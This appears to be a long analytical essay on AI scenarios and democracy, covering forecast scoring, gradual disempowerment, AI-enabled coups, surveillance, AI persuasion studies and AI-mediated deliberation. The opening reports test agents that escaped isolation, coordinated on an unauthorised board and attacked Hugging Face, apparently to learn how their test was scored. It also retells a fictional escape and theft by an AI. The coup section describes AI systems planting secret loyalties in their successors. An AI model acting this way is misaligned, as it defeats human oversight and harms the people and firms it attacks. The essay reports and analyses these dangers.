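Diplomacy correctly predicted the kind of accident that would happen, but it happened more than a year earlier than the scenario had it. In the scenario, an AI agent called Nova escapes from its developer's control in late 2027, copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, whereas Nova runs cryptocurrency scams.

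The political response has been weaker than in the story, where the American president asks companies to pause deployment and a summit in Washington soon agrees to pool money for safety research. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI paused some of its training. Less than three months have passed since the attack, so more may follow. So far, the episode suggests that a frightening accident can get rivals talking, which is far short of the alliance in "To Light".

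Take-off looks closer to actual events than it did in 2025. In it, AI companies hand more and more of their research to AI agents by mid-2026. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic is describing its own product, though, and writing code is only part of research. When Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

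Arms Race is the hardest scenario to judge. In it, the American president starts a secret project in mid-2026 that only 200 people know about. If that had happened, outsiders would see roughly what they see now.

### What a scenario can show

A good scenario can show that its parts are compatible. One coherent description of a world with both AGI and independent states refutes the claim that no such world is possible, even if that world is very unlikely. The description must be detailed enough to reveal contradictions, so it makes sense to ask for a timeline and a day in somebody's life. Even then, it proves only that nobody has found a contradiction yet.

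A scenario can also show what a goal would require. *Licensed Utopia* depends on a technique for detecting when an AI is being deceptive. "To Light" depends on something very similar, though Yass imagines quite different politics from Özcan and colleagues. If many different routes to a good outcome require the same step, that step is worth working on even if each route is improbable. This reasoning is strongest when the writers work independently, and they often don't. Two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the best-known recent AI scenario, *AI 2027*, advised the Centre for Future Generations, and the centre also used that scenario's estimates of computing power.

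What a scenario can't show is that it is likely. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. A reader who finds every step quite believable should still expect the story to fail about nine times in ten.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
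| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A full contest timeline had at least 46 events, two for each of 23 years. If each event had a 95% chance of happening and they were all independent, the whole timeline would come true about 9% of the time. Yet added detail tends to make a story more convincing. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then break off relations. They asked others how likely a break in relations was for any reason. The first group gave a higher probability, which can't be right because a break for any reason includes a break that follows an invasion.

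The steps in a scenario are seldom independent. A successful treaty on inspections, for example, might make the next treaty easier. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole scenario has about a 50% chance. The correct calculation multiplies each step's chance given all the steps before it, but scenario writers almost never supply those numbers.

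Many of the steps also aren't necessary for peace, such as the shape of the drones in "To Light". And a low chance for each peaceful story doesn't make peace itself unlikely, because there may be many routes to it. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 5% chance each would add up to a 50% chance. The multiplication is a good argument against betting on one particular utopia, but it is little help in estimating how likely war is.

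Working backwards from a good ending can also lead writers to assume convenient facts. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. He said they would write about a virus that spread slowly and masks that worked unusually well, and governments that relied on those stories would plan badly. He thought contestants would likewise make AI easy to control because their endings depended on it. He suggested that a hopeful story may include actions that are very hard to carry out, but should take the facts people can't choose as they most probably are.

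I think the most useful test for any peaceful scenario is whether its good outcome depends on human effort or on luck. One of the organisers agreed that outcomes due to effort were more interesting. Wagner later admitted that his own world fails in a milder way, since he made adopting new institutions sound effortless when it would take a great deal of work. By this test, Yass's alliance is a legitimate ambition, but his readable AI depends partly on a fact about machines that effort may not be able to change.

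### Scoring the dated claims

A scenario is easier to judge when its claims include dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with predictions for particular months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

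Pace here means the progress made divided by the progress predicted. Suppose a scenario has the best score on some test rising from 40% to 80% in a year, but the actual score reaches only 66%. The gain is 26 of the predicted 40 points, so the pace is 65%. At that pace, a stage two years ahead in the scenario would take a little over three years to arrive. A reader can therefore keep the order of events and move the dates, which is more helpful than calling the scenario right or wrong.

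The writers graded their own predictions, though anyone can check them against the published scores. A more serious limitation is that the grading covers the easiest part of the forecast. Being roughly right about test scores in 2025 is some reason to trust the same people about test scores in 2027, but a much weaker reason to trust them about what a president or a central committee will do.

Some of the political questions could be scored too. The Centre for Future Generations defined its binding agreement precisely enough to check whether one exists, and as of October 2026 none does. It also asked whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. AISI's finding that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at cyber tasks suggests that it is, since Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. But the centre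 gave no probabilities, so the answers can't show that it was wrong. The contest's rule that the future should look bright can't be scored.

### Do such stories steer policy?

Critics of AI narratives worry less about whether the stories come true than about their effects in the meantime. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly performed picture of a desirable future that technology will bring. It compares manifesto-like texts from three sources: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed technology up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised people today. The paper concludes that each kind of narrative treats the path of AI as settled in advance and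 so narrows the choices that politicians consider. Warnings of extinction lead to calls for central control, and the push for faster technology leads to a rejection of regulation, while some critics of present harms come to think reform is futile.

Three texts are a small sample, and one of them fits the conclusion badly. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, the Distributed AI Research Institute holds that people can reshape AI or refuse it, so it does not treat AI as inevitable. They also analyse only the content of the texts, which cannot show whether any government acted on them. A study they cite, by Bareis and Katzenbach, is better evidence about governments. It found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive.

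In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) observes that the people who talk most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it, and he calls their forecasts "politics masked as predictions". He argues that talk of a future catastrophe makes the developers look indispensable and draws attention away from the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm controls. He gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest obligations on very large models.

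A speaker's motives don't settle whether a forecast is true, and the break-in at Hugging Face has made at least one of the supposedly theoretical dangers real. O'Sullivan's point about attention still holds, because a legislature has limited time. His charge of self-interest applies less well to the peaceful scenarios, whose writers mostly don't build AI, though they openly hope to influence policy. The Future of Life Institute listed inspiration for its policy work and better messaging among the contest's aims, and reports that several of its policy initiatives came out of an earlier worldbuilding event in 2019.

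The charge of inevitability also partly applies to the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre declined to give likelihoods, yet it says on the first page of its study that futures without disruption are "unlikely" and that there is no business-as-usual scenario. That may well be true, but ten stories chosen for their usefulness to planners can't establish it.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the contest, replies that media depictions of the future are overwhelmingly dystopian. Yelizarova argues that a hopeful future is harder to imagine in detail because its author has to solve problems that a dystopia can leave unsolved. Aguirre compares society to a parent. A parent who thinks only about what might hurt a child will keep the child away from lions but give little thought to what the child might become.

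They offer no count of films or novels to support the claim of bias, although the contest produced a hint of it. Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many entries were about giant corporations and the climate, even though the competition paid people to be hopeful. Hopeful scenarios can give people more ideas about what to aim for, but they can't correct a biased estimate of the odds, because reading about peaceful futures doesn't make someone who has watched too many films about killer robots a better forecaster. The finalists' worlds include rule by lot, digital nations and a supercomputer in Antarctica, so someone who read them all would be unlikely to think that any one future was inevitable.

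## Would advanced AI strengthen or undermine existing political institutions?

Advanced AI would change the conditions in which parliaments, courts and elections work. Governments might need their citizens less. Citizens and officials might find out far more about each other. Drafting a law, or persuading people to vote for it, might take very little work. Each of these changes could help or harm democracy.

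### Why rulers need the people they rule

Voting is only part of people's influence over their governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of the rest comes from the state's need for its people. A state needs workers to run its economy and offices, taxpayers to fund it, and soldiers and police officers to defend it and keep order. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the secret police might refuse orders.

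AI that can do these jobs would weaken that leverage. The result would be gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a plot by machines or a sudden breakthrough, because firms, ministries and individuals would each choose AI where it works better or more cheaply, and those who held back would fall behind.

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century. People earn money by working, and firms decide what to make based on what people buy. If AI does most of the work, less money goes to workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version. In the mild one, people live comfortably on dividends or a state income, while more and more of the economy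 serves purposes they don't choose. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some can no longer afford necessities.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could spread even if few people believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later be led into the same behaviour with a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows that machines can pass on a cultural pattern, though the harm was small and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent the behaviour.

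The state would lose its dependence on its citizens in several ways. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace police officers. AI might also draft and interpret the law until citizens needed an AI to understand their own rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which relies on oil or other outside income and so has less need to keep taxpayers content.

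The same change also has a hopeful version, in which people influence the state as voters and owners instead of as workers. An employee who depends on one firm for the rent may keep quiet about politics, whereas someone with a secure income from elsewhere is freer to campaign or attend council meetings. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations after losing power, so the example supports the mild version better than the severe one.

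### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI weakened people's position in the economy, relying on checks and balances might only move the problem. People could use the state to restore their position, for example by having it tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Citizens could then buy food again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the state also regulated AI-made media to protect them, it would gain power over what they read.

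Influence between the systems can do harm as well as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues add that the incentive to replace people with something cheaper or better exists in all three systems, so none may be left working well enough to correct the others.

How bad this becomes depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that AI directly costs people *d* points of influence, and that each point lost leads to the loss of a further *r* points elsewhere. If *r* is below 1, the losses add up to

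total loss = d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r)

Suppose people start with 100 points and lose 10 directly to AI. If *r* is 0.5, they lose 20 points in total. If it is 0.8, they lose 50, and at 0.9 they lose all 100. If losses provoke resistance instead, *r* is negative and the total is below 10. These figures are invented. People who trust in checks and balances think *r* is negative and Kulveit and colleagues think it is positive, but neither side has measured it.

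History offers examples of both. Industrialisation made factory owners rich enough to buy politicians, but it also produced trade unions and was followed by much wider voting rights. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the unions were strong because factories could not run without workers.

### How convincing is gradual disempowerment?

Norway earns a great deal from oil and still has one of the world's highest democracy scores. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can survive some loss of the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. This is encouraging for countries that are already working democracies when advanced AI arrives, but the comparison with oil states is limited because Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

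Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory that political power comes mainly from economic usefulness. Most of them no longer work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who run the institutions that count the votes. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a democracy when almost everyone in it has stopped working.

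*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash, a war or a political backlash could interrupt the process. Progress might also stop before AI can do some jobs, and a small group of indispensable workers can have a lot of leverage, as strikes by air traffic controllers have shown.

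But rising wages wouldn't prove that the danger had passed. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over one task after another, and wages grow at first but collapse before AI can do every task. Workers could therefore be doing well shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power.

A better warning system would track influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Legislative complexity has the same weakness as Atreides's tariff schedule, since a law's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to use. For now, estimates of the risk are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction.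 They call the risk substantial but give no probability of their own.

### Seizing power without soldiers

People could also lose their leverage suddenly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how one person or a small group might use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. At present, a coup needs human soldiers. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

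A rough calculation shows how much protection comes from a plot needing many participants. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of 1,000 participants exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With 20 participants, it is about 82%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since many will wait to see who is winning, but a plotter who can replace most of them with machines has far fewer people who might expose the plot.

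Forethought describes several routes to this position. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders, and the robots' designers might never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal. The head of an AI company might have its AI systems build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached systems the army had bought. Or a few people might have sole access to the best AI for planning, weapons design and hacking, and use it to take control of machines other people had deployed.

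Armies are cautious about new weapons, but Forethought argues that rivalry between states would push them to automate extensively anyway, and that they might skip the checks in a crisis. A plotter wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

All these routes require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published its analysis. AI has become much better at hacking since then, but that is weak evidence about when robots will be able to seize and hold a building. Exclusive access may therefore become a risk before a fully automated army does.

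Automation could also make coups harder, because plotters can't win over a machine by offering it a ministry or threatening its family. Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, even when a commander insists that they are lawful, but acknowledges that people may be reluctant to trust a machine with such judgements. A machine that refused correctly would protect the constitution better than a frightened conscript, but if it misread the law, nobody could easily overrule it.

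Forethought's other safeguards don't rely on the AI's own judgement. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Independent auditors could check AI systems for secret loyalties. Forethought concedes that a determined leader might dismantle these protections. But removing some of them requires other people's consent, and a leader who never gets a clear opportunity may never try. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree to such rules early, since any of them might be the victim of someone else's coup.

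### Who checks on whom?

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a good and a bad scenario for how information could shift power. In the good one, every citizen has an AI agent that checks politicians' claims. If a minister announces that crime has halved, the agent looks up the figures and what the minister said about them three years ago. Page expects politicians to make fewer dubious claims once they know voters can challenge them almost immediately.

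He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true statements from false ones, by about as much as people who used ordinary internet searches. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it suggests that AI's main advantage would be saving effort. People who don't look things up now might not ask an agent either. An agent could comment without being asked, but then its designers would be choosing which claims deserved attention.

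Agents could also monitor how politicians behave. In 2016, Brazilian activists started Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Rosie can check far more receipts than a handful of volunteers could read, but only because the claims are public.

Page's bad scenario is a universal Stasi, named after East Germany's secret police. Towards the end of the regime, the Stasi had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, or about one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. Few states could spare so many people from other work. With AI, a state could in effect assign an agent to each citizen to read their messages and chatbot conversations and report early signs of disloyalty. Watching 16 million people would cost about $2.2 billion a year at the $140 per person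 that Bostrom assumes for his freedom tags.

Page thinks the good scenario requires agents that serve the individual, and enough competition and openness to stop AI companies from slanting what the agents say. These conditions seem necessary, but they overlook that a government can force people to hand over their data, while citizens can check only what the government publishes or somebody leaks. Even an honest agent couldn't audit a minister's secret accounts. Laws on public records and private data may therefore matter as much as the quality of the agents.

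In China, where those laws are weak, local unrest increased the demand for facial recognition technology, according to a study of government purchases that Page cites.

### The limits of watching everyone

A government with total surveillance still has to decide whom to act against. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that anyone using a system to predict disloyalty must set a threshold for suspicion. If the threshold is low, the police harass many loyal people, who may turn against the regime, and if it is high, they miss real opponents.

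Suppose that 16,000 of a country's 16 million people are active opponents. These figures are invented.

| Threshold | Opponents caught | Opponents missed | Loyal citizens accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags 90% of opponents and 2% of everyone else | 14,400 | 1,600 | about 320,000 |
| High: flags 50% of opponents and 0.1% of everyone else | 8,000 | 8,000 | about 16,000 |

The article says that rulers swing between tightening control and abruptly loosening it, and gives China as its example. It also suggests that surveillance works partly because people who believe the state sees everything will censor themselves, even when it doesn't.

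This is a good argument against an infallible police state, but a weaker one against a durable one. More accurate AI would reduce both kinds of error at once. AI could also make second checks easier, so that the police only visited people whom several systems had flagged. A regime that rules by fear can also tolerate many false accusations, at least until people conclude that loyalty no longer protects them.

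*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also argues that the political effects of AI depend on how capable a country's institutions are, how strong its civil society is, and how people there adopt the technology. If so, the same software could have different effects in two countries, and buying it would not automatically strengthen an autocracy.

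### Laws by automated petition

In some countries, citizens can put a law to a vote themselves. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures collected within 18 months can force a national vote on changing the constitution. The political scientist David Altman has long regarded such procedures as "safety valves", because they can release public discontent before it turns into something worse. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI could overwhelm these procedures by making it cheap to draft a proposal, find people who will sign it and persuade others to vote for it.

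He imagines a European country in the spring of 2029. An AI system with secret backers identifies widespread anxiety about immigration and the economy. It drafts an initiative for mass deportations, then directs a signature drive that takes days instead of years. Fake personas posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for the measure in thousands of online forums, in perfect local dialect. It passes with 58% of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow.

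This is fiction, as Altman says, and his real examples are less dramatic. A fake recording of a candidate discussing vote-rigging circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, but Altman says only that it may have swayed a close result. The three steps of his argument are also not equally strong. AI can already draft a competent legal text, but it is less certain to make signature drives easy, because real people still have to sign. A signature requirement filters out weak causes partly because collecting names is hard, so software that finds every likely supporter would let more of them through. Legislators could respond by raising the number of signatures or requiring people to sign in person, though this would also hurt honest campaigns with little money.

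Swiss voters have rejected about nine in ten popular initiatives, so getting a proposal onto the ballot doesn't guarantee that it will pass. Having many more proposals could still do damage, since voters who face forty questions a year instead of four can't study them all, and a small organised group may win when most people stay at home. But Altman's worst outcome depends on the last step, mass persuasion, and researchers have now tested how well AI can persuade people.

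### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The study is a preprint, first posted in June 2026 and since revised. AISI funded it and employs several of its authors.

In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, to show how much ratings drift without persuasion. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight paid hours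 to research them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

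The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 on a comparable basis, but the change in the debaters' own performance was small enough to be due to chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly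 tell when a partner gave them false information. The experiments didn't test fact-checking agents like Page's, which would be an obvious remedy.

A final experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7.

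The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Although the effect fades, two weeks may be long enough in a referendum, because a campaign only has to hold people's opinions until they vote. Reaching voters is harder than reaching the participants, who were paid volunteers and talked with a stranger for fifteen minutes. Few voters will do that in their free time. Real campaigners may also be friends or neighbours, whom people already trust.

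AI removes the limit on how many conversations a campaign can hold. Talking to a million voters for fourteen minutes each would take about 233,000 hours, or nearly a thousand canvassers working full-time for six weeks. An AI could hold those conversations in an evening if the voters were willing to talk.

If both sides had equally good AI, their efforts to persuade people might partly cancel out, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test one AI against another. They suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But they point out that equal access would still leave power with the companies that build the systems, because a company can decide which positions its model will argue for.

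### Ownership, inspection and bargaining power

Who owns the AI matters for all of these mechanisms. A company that supplied most voters' agents could influence both what they learn about politicians and which campaigns get help. In Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier proposes a public option, an AI developed to offset the power of private companies. He thinks AI can spread power as well as concentrate it, for example by helping legislators write bills with less reliance on lobbyists. Altman also wants AI platforms that serve the public interest. But a public system would need protection from ministers, or the government would gain the control over voters' information that people fear companies will have. Several independent owners, some of them public, would be safer than any single one, and the same is true of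 suppliers to an army.

Inspection is the other safeguard in almost every proposal. Altman recommends independent audits of algorithms and watermarks that identify AI-made content. Watermarks may be less useful than he hopes, as Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. They could still help investigators show that messages apparently from ten thousand angry mothers came from one computer program. Surveillance and military systems would need inspectors whom the government can't dismiss, such as judges or members of the opposition.

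Neither safeguard replaces bargaining power, because a government that no longer needs its citizens can ignore an auditor's report. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue progressively to support people's incomes and their role in important industries, and developing AI delegates that can argue for a person's interests at machine speed. They describe limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, since a country that accepts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

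*AI and Political Freedom* (Botvinick, 2026) connects these worries to the existing decline of democracy. Botvinick leads research on AI and the rule of law at Anthropic and is a senior fellow at Yale Law School. According to the publisher's description, he expects mass unemployment to make voters more receptive to authoritarian leaders, security crises to give governments an excuse to abuse emergency powers, and AI in the intelligence services to tempt politicians to spy on their opponents. He wants to reinforce democratic institutions first and eventually build "richer and more engaging forms of citizen participation". This route to autocracy begins while people still have the vote. It requires AI to frighten enough voters and give an ambitious leader better tools, but not to have replaced the workforce or the army.

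Efforts to use AI to strengthen democracy are still small. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) calls the current projects "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". Timing matters because people have the most leverage before automation has gone far. A parliament can legislate limits on military AI while the army still consists mainly of people who might refuse an illegal order, and unions can demand a share of AI profits while a strike still stops production.

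## Can AI help large groups decide together?

People who want to use their leverage while they still have it need a way to agree on what to demand. An election lets millions take part as equals, but most voters spend little time on any one question. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study an issue over several weekends, gives them time to think but has room for only a hundred or so. The political scientist James Fishkin calls this a trilemma, because equality, mass participation and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* considers whether AI could ease it by reducing the resources that discussion takes. Liquid democracy would instead let busy people pass their votes to someone they trust, and futarchy would let voters choose the goals and use betting markets to choose the policies.

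### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe how a group of about five people uses it to discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion.
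2. A language model drafts a number of candidate "group statements", perhaps 32, that try to express what the members have in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system combines these predictions as if they were ballots and shows the group the statements that do best.
4. The members rank those statements themselves, which produces a winner.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too.
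6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes. The simulated election in step 3 uses a voting rule that prevents two near-identical drafts of a popular compromise from splitting its support and letting a less popular statement win.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through an online platform. Only 200 formed a representative sample of the population. To compare the machine with people, the team set up 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the comparison covered only the first half of the procedure, with no critique round. The machine had a bigger advantage in speed,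 taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, roughly the effect of one person changing sides in every fifth group. Agreement did not rise when people only read each other's opinions. But groups showed signs of similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who mediates.

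The 200 representative participants met online for three one-hour sessions in the spring of 2023 and discussed nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants did not hear from experts, as they would have in a full citizens' assembly. The machine doesn't check facts, so if a group starts with a shared mistake, the machine may produce a well-written statement that repeats it.

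### From five people to a city

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on whether AI can help a group find a correct answer. The researchers gave 138 groups of three people a hiring problem. Everyone knew four facts about each of three candidates, and each member privately knew two more. Nobody could identify the best candidate without hearing what the others knew.

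All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (33%) and in 52 of 92 groups with an AI facilitator (57%). The AI didn't have the answer either. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and raised an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. A good human chair does the same things, though most meetings don't have one. Such a chair might have done as well as the AI, since the comparison was only with groups that had no facilitator.

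Public bodies mostly use AI for simpler jobs. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers cases from 22 countries and finds that using AI to sort comments, answer questions and translate is especially widespread. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse a consultation. In Finland, more than 18,000 people joined a consultation on Polis, a platform that groups people by how they vote on each other's comments. Weinberg's *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes Engaged California, a state programme that began by gathering views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Officials use these tools to learn what people think but still make the decisions themselves.

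The London borough of Camden is attempting something closer to mass deliberation. Demos, the think tank leading the trial, reports in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that more than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care. Then 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect the borough's population, discussed the subject in three online sessions. The organisers planned to put the resulting ideas to the wider public and then return to the 41 for final conclusions. The design is sensible, but much of the trilemma remains, because about 97% of first-phase participants answered the question but did not deliberate.

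Large consultations are also where minority views are most likely to disappear. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could merge these into a general point about "community impact" without anyone noticing. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. The Habermas Machine did better. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The critique round is a likely reason, because people could object if their view was missing. People who send comments to a city usually can't do that. Weinberg wants them to be able to see how the tool classified their comments and flag mistakes, which would give them part of that opportunity.

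Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions alone. He also points out that a language model generated the questions and the designers vetted them, although deciding what to discuss is a large part of politics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

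Tessler and colleagues reply, correctly, that a group statement can record a disagreement. But a system that selects statements by approval will favour vague ones if people approve of vagueness. Nearly everyone can endorse a statement that the country should balance the economy and the environment, but a minister can't use it to decide whether to build an airport. The most serious weakness of AI mediation as a way of governing seems to be that it produces a text, which somebody else still has to turn into a decision.

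People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, the result will be biased even if the AI mediates fairly.

### Sending an AI to the meeting

An AI mediator can summarise a thousand opinions in seconds, but people who want to read them all still need just as long. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the average opinion was 65 words long. A thousand opinions of that length would take more than four hours to read at a normal speed. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

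*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) offers some evidence on how well such representatives would stand in for people. Shao took 100 groups that had discussed a Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. The AI groups reached full consensus much more often than the human groups had. Adjusted for the fifth of people who never posted, the gap was about 34 percentage points with the models in chat mode and about 44 in reasoning mode. The AI groups' consensus also did not indicate that they had found the right answer.

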